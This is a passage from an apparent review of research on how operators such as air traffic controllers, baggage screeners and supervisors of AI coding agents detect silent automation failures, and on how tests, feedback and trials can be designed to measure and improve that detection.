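The abstract claims that the fictional aircraft improved supervision, but the results only weakly support this. All 16 participants reported all seven anomalies, so the fictional aircraft could not have improved the hit rate. The two groups did not differ significantly in how quickly they reported anomalies, how quickly they responded when the automation failed, or how directly they then routed the aircraft. Participants with fictional aircraft did report higher concentration, and their rate of mouse clicks changed less when they took over.

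Participants with fictional aircraft also raised more false alarms. Five of the eight reported at least one event that was not an anomaly, such as two aircraft passing close to each other, compared with one of the eight without fictional aircraft. Badea takes this as a sign of better awareness of the traffic, but it could equally reflect a lower threshold for reporting. With groups this small, a split at least this uneven would arise by chance about 12% of the time.

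Participants detected every anomaly. They knew what kinds to expect and met one about every ten minutes. Most of them, with or without fictional aircraft, said that this had helped them stay vigilant. The anomalies may therefore have kept participants vigilant, as the fictional aircraft were meant to do. Badea recommends longer runs with more time between anomalies to find out whether fictional aircraft help when failures are rare.

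Unlike the fictional threats in threat image projection, the fictional aircraft in the experiment were easy to recognise. They were blue and had their own symbol, and participants knew that they alone had to manage these aircraft. The aircraft added work but did not test whether anyone would notice an automation failure. Badea made them recognisable for ethical reasons, so that nobody would mistake a game for a real emergency.

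Safety is another reason for this. If a screener mistakes a fictional gun for a real one, staff lose a few seconds, but a controller who mistakes a fictional conflict for a real one may turn a real aircraft into the path of another. A hidden test in live traffic would therefore have to end before the controller gives an instruction. The display could reveal that a conflict is fictional as soon as the controller selects one of the two aircraft. But many controllers would give the instruction by radio without touching the display first, so hidden tests seem safer in a simulator, or on a copy of the live traffic that a controller watches while someone else directs the aircraft.

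### Questions about real traffic

Asking operators about aircraft already on the screen avoids the risk that they will react to traffic that isn't there. Kim, Borst and Mulder (2022), in *Situation Awareness Prompts*, tested such questions with eight staff and students at Delft who supervised a fully automated sector. About every 100 seconds, a window beside the radar display asked a yes-or-no question, and participants had 30 seconds to answer. The window kept a count of right and wrong answers, with unanswered questions counted as wrong.

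Kim and colleagues compared two sets of questions. The easier set covered what was on the screen and what it meant, such as whether an aircraft was a heavy type. The harder set replaced the simplest questions with ones about the future, such as whether a conflict between two aircraft would become critical in a given number of minutes. Every participant worked with both sets. The automation failed after 7 or 29 minutes of supervision, and an alarm announced the failure.

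Participants rated their workload every two minutes. When they had to take over after 29 minutes, their ratings rose less if they had been answering the harder questions. Safety did not clearly improve. No two aircraft came closer than the required five miles with either set of questions, and the sets did not differ significantly in how long the collision alarm was active or how many instructions participants gave.

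These results provide little evidence about missed failures, because the alarm meant that participants did not have to detect the failure themselves. All participants answered questions, so the experiment cannot show whether asking questions is better than not asking them. Some of the harder questions were unclear, which led participants to guess. A count of right and wrong answers is poor feedback if operators can't tell whether a wrong answer came from a lapse of attention or a badly worded question.

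Questions and hidden tests also measure different abilities. A question in the window about whether two particular aircraft are in conflict tests whether the controller can judge that pair, but it also directs the controller's attention to the pair. The answer could therefore reveal that the controller misjudged the geometry, but not that the controller never checks pairs without an alert.

### Tests that operators can recognise

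A fictional item may differ from a real one in some small way, such as an unnaturally sharp edge. Screeners who learn to spot this will do well on the tests without getting any better at finding weapons, and feedback after each test helps them learn it. Suppose that 40% of test items have such an edge and the screener always catches those, but catches only 70% of the others. The measured hit rate is then

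0.40 + (0.60 × 0.70) = 0.82

If the screener learns to recognise 70% of the test items, the measured hit rate rises to 91%, while the hit rate for real weapons stays at 70%. The supervisor would see a gain of 9 points and might credit it to feedback.

Air traffic controllers can also learn to recognise test conflicts if the tests always involve unfamiliar call signs or begin a few minutes after the supervisor sits down. Recordings of real conflicts with changed call signs would be harder to recognise as tests. To check, a centre could mix test conflicts with recordings of harmless traffic and ask controllers which ones are tests. If controllers do better than chance, their hit rate on tests is not a reliable measure of how well they detect real failures.

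Tests that nobody can recognise also have drawbacks. Badea points out that they stress operators by artificially raising the stakes, and that repeated fictional threats may make people less responsive to real ones. A screener who has found 160 fictional weapons in a month will assume that the next one is fictional too. This does little harm as long as the screener has to report the item before learning whether it was a test. The same assumption would be dangerous if a controller who saw two aircraft converging could wait to see whether the conflict was real.

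### Distraction and the timing of tests

Some participants in Badea's experiment found the fictional aircraft distracting. Participants who gave these aircraft the same priority as real ones were slower to report the one loss of separation among the anomalies than those who gave them low priority or treated them as a game. These subgroups had only four, two and two members, so the pattern is only suggestive. The participant with controller training disliked having to solve every conflict by moving only the fictional aircraft, because moving just one side in a conflict is usually inefficient.

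Participants who had experienced an early failure found the tool with the questions more useful, but also more annoying. Kim and colleagues concluded that it might be too distracting for live work and would be better suited to training.

Centres that test controllers during live operations have to choose between testing when traffic is light, which is safer, and testing when misses are most likely. The controller in the earlier example missed the two airliners while rerouting other aircraft around a storm, and a test in light traffic would not have revealed that weakness. In a simulator, an instructor can make the controller as busy as needed without putting anyone at risk.

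### Learning only the failures shown

In the test by Bahner and colleagues, students who had practised with unannounced faults were no better prepared for a wrong diagnosis. At the last fault, the aid raised the alarm but named the wrong fault, and 74% of all students ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. Students who caught the error had checked 89% of the relevant readings at earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who did not. Practice with silent failures had led students to monitor the system more when the aid gave no alarm, but not to check its diagnoses more carefully.

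An earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues summarise had the opposite result. Students who had encountered wrong diagnoses in training checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not look around more between alarms. Training thus seems to improve little besides checking of the function that failed. Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include failures of every function the automation performs.

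They also regard this narrow effect as partly desirable. An operator who stops trusting a reliable diagnosis because the alarm once failed would waste time on needless checks. They cite Muir and Moray, who found that distrust did spread between functions, so the separation may depend on how distinct the functions seem to the operator.

The experiments do not establish whether what operators learn from failures with one cause carries over to failures of the same function with other causes. Bahner and colleagues do not report whether the faults the aid missed in the test resembled those it had missed in training. Controllers who have practised only with failures caused by outdated flight plans may therefore still miss silent conflicts with other causes. Hofer and Schwaninger's condition that the library of threats be varied suggests the same risk for screeners.

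A centre could test whether training improves monitoring in general by leaving one cause of failure out of practice. Suppose controllers practise with silent conflicts caused by flight plans and altitudes, and are later tested on those and on some caused by changes of speed. If they catch 80% of the familiar kinds but only 50% of the new kind, the same as before training, they have learned where two kinds of failure occur but have not become better at monitoring in general. Reporting only the average would hide this difference, which matters because the program's next software update may well replace the familiar failures with new ones.

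## Testing whether the gain lasts to later failures

Miss feedback is meant to help the controller catch the next real failure, which may come months later and have a different cause. To test this, a trial must stop the feedback, let the automation work correctly for a while, and then make it fail again. It also needs a comparison group that missed the same first failure but received no feedback. Sethumadhavan's experiment included a second failure but did not vary the feedback between groups. Bahner and colleagues gave feedback, but only to students who had also practised with failures.

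### A trial with later failures

Suppose that trainees supervise a simulated sector with a conflict-detection program. They all hear beforehand that the program sometimes misses conflicts and that an instructor may review their work. The trial then has five steps:

1. The program works correctly for half an hour, then misses a conflict because of an outdated flight plan. The two aircraft pass four miles apart and no alarm sounds, so a trainee who overlooks the conflict sees no sign of it afterwards.
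2. The evaluator assigns the trainees who missed it to three groups at random. One group gets miss feedback, a replay showing which pair was in conflict and since when. Another gets summary feedback: "You and the program dealt with 19 of the last 20 conflicts." The third gets a message of similar length about the timetable.
3. The program works correctly for another hour.
4. The program misses two more conflicts, an hour apart, and nobody gets feedback on either. One has the same cause as the first, and the other has a new cause, such as an unexpected change of speed. Half of each group meets the familiar cause first.
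5. The trainees return a few weeks later for a session with one more failure.

| Part of the trial | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Random assignment of people who missed the first failure | The group with feedback was better or worse to begin with |
| Group without feedback | People improve anyway through practice or after a first failure |
| Group with summary feedback | Knowing that one missed something is enough, without knowing what |
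| Same announcement of a review to everybody | People check more because they expect a review |
| Correct automation before the next failure | Feedback makes people alert for only a few minutes |
| Failure with a new cause | People have learned to spot only one kind of failure |
| No feedback after later failures | New feedback keeps the gain alive |
| Pairs that come close without being in conflict | People report conflicts more readily but judge them no better |

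The automation has to work correctly for long enough before the next failure that complacency can return. In the gauge experiments by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, complacency appeared after about 20 minutes. If the next failure came after ten minutes, people might do well only because they had not yet become complacent again. The session a few weeks later is closer to what a controller experiences, although trainees who return to a laboratory will probably expect something to go wrong.

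A trainee who notices the second failure learns that the program still fails, even if nobody mentions it. By the third failure, the groups may therefore differ both in the feedback they received and in how many failures they have noticed. The second failure gives a cleaner comparison of the feedback, so half of each group should encounter the new cause then.

Failures must also be hard to predict. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) used a driving simulator in which the automated steering drifted off course without warning. They repeated four levels of severity six times each and mixed in 24 failures that occurred only once, so that drivers could not rehearse a few fixed responses. But every 15-second trial contained a failure of some size. A study of rare failures can also vary them, by changing the place, timing and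 surrounding traffic, but it cannot present them this often.

### How many people the trial needs

Suppose that 50% of the people without feedback miss the second failure, and that miss feedback lowers this to 30%. The evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting such a difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level. If each person contributes one result, the number needed in each group is

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.4 × 0.6) + 0.84 × √(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7)]² / (0.5 − 0.3)² ≈ 93

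The 0.4 is the average of the two miss rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve for the 5% level and the 80% chance.

The trial needs three groups of 93, or 279 people, all of whom must have missed the first failure. If half of all trainees miss it, the evaluator has to recruit about 558. The centre with 50 controllers in the earlier example could not run this trial alone, so it would have to join other centres or rely on experiments with students.

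Other questions need even more people:

| What the evaluator wants to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| Misses fall from 50% to 30% | 93 |
| The same fall, with a 2.5% level because two kinds of feedback are each compared with none | 113 |
| Misses fall from 50% to 40% | 388 |
| A gain of 20 percentage points at one failure has gone by a later one | About 190 |

The last row assumes that a person's results at the second and third failures are unrelated. To show that a gain has faded, an evaluator has to test the difference between the gains at those two failures. A common mistake is to conclude that the gain has faded because it is significant at the second failure but not at the third. A gain of 18 points may be significant and one of 15 points not, even though the 3-point difference could easily be chance.

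Testing each person on more failures reduces the number of people needed. If a person's results at two later failures have a correlation of 0.3, averaging them lowers the requirement from 93 to about 61 people per group. However, the average can show a gain even when the whole gain came at the earlier failure.

### Success and failure messages in the gauge task

Singh, Tiwari and Singh (2010), in *Performance Feedback, Mental Workload and Monitoring Efficiency*, tested feedback with a version of the gauge task. Twenty students worked with automation that caught 87.5% of malfunctions. The experimenters randomly assigned ten students to "success" feedback and ten to "failure" feedback, then compared how many of the automation's failures the students caught in two half-hour sessions.

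| Feedback | First session | Second session | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 80.5% | 67.1% | −13.3 |
| Failure | 83.5% | 48.4% | −35.2 |

Detection fell in both groups, and it fell significantly more in the group given failure feedback (F(1, 18) = 4.67, p < .05). Singh and colleagues nevertheless conclude that feedback did not affect detection, because the groups' averages over both sessions did not differ significantly. If the feedback came between the sessions, that average is the wrong measure, since half of it comes from a session before anyone had received feedback.

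It is unclear whether the feedback came between the two sessions. The paper describes them in its results as before and after the feedback, but its procedure puts the feedback after the end of the task. If the procedure is right, both groups worked under the same conditions throughout, and the difference between them must be due to chance.

The messages also differed from miss feedback. They were assigned at random, so some students were apparently told they had failed after doing well, and none learned which malfunction they had overlooked. If the larger fall was real, it may show that people try less hard after a discouraging verdict, which is a reason for a supervisor not to open a review with one. Because every student received one message or the other, the experiment can't show how detection would have changed without feedback.

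*Multi-Task Performance in Computer-Aided Systems* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2008) appears to describe the same experiment, presenting it as the third in a series, so it should not be counted twice. The 2010 paper also cites an experiment by Singh, Hilburn and Parasuraman (1999), in which feedback during the task had no significant effect on complacency. Such feedback is closer to what a simulator instructor would give, but the 2010 paper reports only the result, so it doesn't show what kind of message failed.

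The 2008 review describes a different intervention that did help at later failures. Mouloua, Parasuraman and Molloy (1993) had people supervise the gauges with automation that was 87.5% reliable. In the fifth ten-minute block, one group had to monitor the gauges by hand. A second group had to do so only if its detection rate so far was below 55%. The automation then resumed for four more blocks, and people who had done the manual block caught more of its failures than before.

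Ten minutes of manual monitoring makes people look at every gauge, whether or not they know what they missed earlier. A centre choosing between manual practice and feedback on misses would want a trial that compares them, especially since manual practice doesn't require anyone to find the misses first.

### What remains when feedback stops

Researchers studying sustained monitoring have often given people feedback on their performance (knowledge of results) during training and then withdrawn it. In *Intraclass and Interclass Transfer in Training for Vigilance*, Szalma (1997) trained 96 people for 24 minutes and then tested them for 32 minutes without feedback. Participants watched shapes flash on a screen for a fifth of a second each and had to respond to an occasional irregular one. During training, half of them heard a recorded voice say "correct", "false alarm" or "miss".

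Everyone took the same test, which was to notice when two horizontal lines beside a ring were misaligned. Some people trained on this same task. Others trained to notice when one of two dots was farther from a central disk than the other. The rest saw only one dot at a time and trained to notice when it was farther from the disk than usual.

| Training task | Effect of feedback on sensitivity in training | Effect on sensitivity in the test | Effect on the criterion |
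|---|---|---|---|
| Two lines (the test task) | Higher | None found | More cautious, also in the test |
| Two dots | Higher | Higher | More cautious, also in the test |
| One dot | Higher | None found | None in training |

Feedback improved sensitivity in all three training tasks, but only one group still had an advantage after the feedback stopped. An evaluator who measured performance only during training would have judged the feedback successful in all three tasks.

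Oddly, people who had trained on the two dots kept an advantage, but people who had trained on the test task did not. The comparison group had practised the test task for 24 minutes without feedback, which may have been enough to catch up with the people who had received feedback on it. That doesn't explain why training on a different display worked better. With 16 people per group, either result could be due to chance.

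The lasting change in criterion is a problem for anyone who wants fewer misses, because more cautious people miss more at the same sensitivity. The voice in this experiment commented on false alarms as well as misses, which may be why people became cautious. Szalma describes an earlier experiment by Dittmar, Warm and Dember (1985) that tested each kind of feedback separately. Feedback on hits or on false alarms raised sensitivity. Feedback on false alarms made people more cautious, while feedback on hits or on misses made them respond more readily.

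Szalma mentions no gain in sensitivity from feedback on misses. If the same holds for controllers, those who hear only about their misses will intervene more often without judging conflicts any better. A reviewer could add examples of unnecessary interventions, but the resulting caution might cancel some of the gain in hits.

In *Training for Vigilance*, Szalma, Hancock and colleagues (2006) describe this trade-off with two other measures. Positive predictive power is the share of a person's reports that are right, and negative predictive power is the share of the cases the person let pass that were normal. Feedback improved positive predictive power but worsened negative predictive power. They report that people became more cautious but no more sensitive.

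In the earlier example of 1,000 events, controllers caught more failures after miss feedback but also raised more false alarms. The share of their reports that were right would fall from 11% to 5%, while the share of passed events that were normal would rise from 99.6% to 99.8%. The number of missed failures would halve from 4 to 2, even though the second share would rise by only 0.2 percentage points. When failures are rare, it is therefore clearer to report the counts.

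### Learning one kind of judgement

Other monitoring experiments are relevant to whether feedback helps operators catch a failure with a new cause. Wiener argued in 1967 that training in monitoring is mostly general, so practice on one monitoring task should help with almost any other. If he was right, feedback on a conflict caused by an outdated flight plan should help a controller catch one caused by a change of speed.

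Becker, Warm and Dember (1994), whose work Szalma reviews, found narrower effects. They compared two kinds of task. In the first, everything needed for the judgement is on the screen, as when people judge whether one line is longer than another. The second requires a remembered standard, as when people judge whether a line is longer than usual. After training with feedback, people did better on the kind of task they had practised. Training on the first kind did not help with the second, and training on the second helped only a little with the first.

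Performance on one kind of task is also only weakly related to performance on the other. Szalma reports correlations below 0.30 between tasks of different kinds, compared with 0.60 to 0.80 between tasks of the same kind, even when one is visual and the other auditory.

Controllers make both kinds of judgement. They can see at a glance that two aircraft labels show the same altitude, but to notice that an aircraft has sped up, they may have to remember how fast it was flying a minute ago. A trial that used only altitude conflicts could show a lasting gain even if that gain would disappear when the program failed on a speed change. The new failure in the trial should therefore require a different kind of judgement, not just involve different aircraft.

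Some earlier work gives more reason to think that gains last. Szalma cites experiments by Adams and Humes (1963), Wiener (1963) and Warm and colleagues (1973) as showing that the benefits of knowledge of results carry over after it stops. Diaz and Hancock list Wiener and Attwood (1968) among those who think that knowledge of results works by teaching people something, and cite later transfer studies in support. If it only motivated people, the benefit should end soon after the feedback does. Diaz and Hancock's own experiment cannot show whether gains last, because people who received feedback got it until the end.

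In these monitoring tasks, signals come every minute or so, and the person has nothing else to do. The gains carry over to a later test, but that test usually follows within the hour. A controller who keeps a habit under these conditions may still lose it over a month of busy shifts.

### Dependence on feedback

Constant feedback may harm performance once it stops. In a 1984 review of research on motor skills, Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter argued that people can come to rely on feedback to guide them, and so don't learn to judge their own performance. A trainee who hears a tone after every missed conflict has little reason to check whether something went wrong, and will not have practised checking by the time the tone is removed.

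Older experiments on tracking, in which people keep a cursor on a target by turning a knob, suggest when a gain from feedback is likely to last after the feedback stops. Some people heard clicks during training whenever they were on target. After the clicks stopped, they kept their advantage if the display showed their errors clearly. If the target jittered so much that they couldn't see how well they were doing, their performance fell to that of people who had never heard the clicks.

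A silent conflict is more like the jittery display, because nothing tells controllers that they have overlooked it. A message with only the word "miss" would therefore probably create dependence. A replay that highlights the two altitudes and the old flight plan gives trainees something to look for once the messages stop. This is an inference from a very different task, but the trial could test it by giving some trainees only the word and others the replay.

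Dependence on feedback is less of a concern in live operations. The controller in the earlier example would receive feedback on a miss about every two years, too rarely to depend on it. Dependence matters more in a simulator or with inserted tests, where a trainee may get several messages per session. An instructor can then comment on every miss at first, on every second miss later, and on none in the final session. Szalma and colleagues point out that researchers have neglected how such schedules affect accuracy.

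Another way to keep a gain is to repeat the training from time to time. In a 2007 paper on visual search, Wolfe and colleagues showed that people miss far more targets when only 1% or 2% of the images contain one than when half of them do. People missed more because their criterion shifted, making them less willing to report a target, though they were no worse at telling targets from other objects. Several attempts to correct this failed, but a series of short bursts with frequent targets and full feedback worked. Between the bursts, when targets were rare and feedback was poor, people kept the more suitable criterion.

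This effect lasted only in a limited sense, because the next burst always came soon. Wolfe and colleagues also raised the frequency of targets and improved the feedback together, so the bursts cannot show what feedback would achieve alone. For a control centre, the bursts suggest short simulator sessions with many silent conflicts, repeated before the effect of the last session has worn off. The later failures in the trial would measure how often the sessions need to be repeated.

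### Programmers who saw their results

People who supervise AI coding agents face a similar problem, since an agent can deliver code that runs and passes its tests but is wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete two rounds of three short tasks with an agent that edited the code itself. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, made an error that caused the automatic checks to fail in another, and made an error that the checks did not detect in the third, which the researchers call a silent defect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

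In one task, the code was supposed to total a member's charges and subtract any refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Between the rounds, participants saw the results for their first three solutions. They then did much better on the silent defects:

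| Silent defects | First round (36 tasks) | Second round (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Participant did more than run the required checks | 33 | 32 |
| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Resolved the defect | 10 (27.8%) | 18 (51.4%) |

Nearly everyone did some extra checking in both rounds, but in the second round more participants tested the right thing and understood what they saw. The increases in recognised and resolved defects were significant after allowing for large differences between tasks. Participants resolved 8% of the defects in the hardest task and 75% in the easiest.

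All participants saw their results, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of feedback from that of practice. By the second round, they had used the agent for three tasks and knew what sort of exercise to expect. One participant said that learning of a failed task made them suspect a trap in the questions and check more thoroughly. That is sensible in a laboratory, but programmers at work have no reason to expect planted errors.

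Sixteen participants resolved one silent defect and missed the other. Combined with the totals, this means that 26 people missed the defect in the first round, and that 12 of the 25 with a usable second result (48%) resolved the next one. If nobody had learned anything, this share should have been no higher than the first round's 28%, because people who miss one defect tend to be weaker at finding them. Some of them therefore probably improved, but measuring how much the feedback contributed would require a similar group that hadn't seen its results.

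Participants' average confidence in their solutions to the silent-defect tasks hardly changed, from 4.17 in the first round to 4.09 in the second on a scale from 1 to 5. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they had failed to resolve the defect. A centre would therefore learn very little by asking controllers after a review whether they now felt sure of catching the next failure.

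Participants judged their own thoroughness somewhat better. Those who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking almost a point higher on the task where they succeeded. They also tended to report more thorough checking on tasks where they spent longer than usual. These ratings could help an instructor compare one trainee's sessions, but not different trainees.

### One correct task in between

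Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at how long a visible failure keeps people alert. Each failed check came with a comment explaining the problem, so participants learned of the agent's error before they could overlook it. People learn from both this kind of comment and miss feedback that the agent can be wrong, but with miss feedback they also learn that they overlooked an error.

Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The difference was significant in a test that allowed for repeated results from the same person (p = .046). This suggests that one success by the agent can undo the effect of a failure. In interviews before the experiment, one user of AI tools said that a made-up citation had "snapped me out of it", but the experiment suggests that such an effect can be brief.

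However, the 11 results come from only six people and the 24 from another twelve. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of all silent defects and beginners 17%, so a few more beginners among the six could account for much of the difference. The two groups also worked on partly different tasks. The difference remained significant after the researchers adjusted for the average difficulty of each task, but those averages come from only a few people.

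The counts are also slightly inconsistent with another figure in the paper. They add up to 13 of 35 silent defects resolved after a visible failure (37%), but the paper also reports 40%, which would be 14. The overall total of 28 resolved defects is consistent with 14. One significance test (p = .023) fits 13 of 24 and 1 of 11 better than the printed counts, so the missing case probably belongs to the larger group and changes little.

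The success rate was similar, at 39%, for silent defects that came before the visible failure in their round. This comparison is weak evidence of whether visible failures help, because half of those tasks were in the second round, when participants had already experienced a visible failure and seen their results.

This decline was rapid, whereas the Berlin students who had practised with unannounced faults kept up their extra checking through nine correct announcements. Perhaps several failures with feedback teach a habit, while one visible failure makes people more careful only briefly. But a habit of checking may also have been easier to carry over in the Berlin study, where the aid monitored one continuous process, than between programming tasks that were each new and required their own tests.

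Air traffic controllers watch one continuous process, as the Berlin students did, but each pair of aircraft presents a new problem, as each piece of a coding agent's work does for a programmer. Controllers cannot spend ten minutes on a problem as a programmer can. The programmer also knows what to inspect, because the agent hands over one piece of work at a time.

An experiment on this point alone could be small. If the true rates were 50% immediately after a failure and 9% after one correct task, each sequence would need about 19 people, by the formula above. But small experiments that find a significant difference tend to exaggerate it. If the true rates were 50% and 30%, each sequence would again need 93 people.
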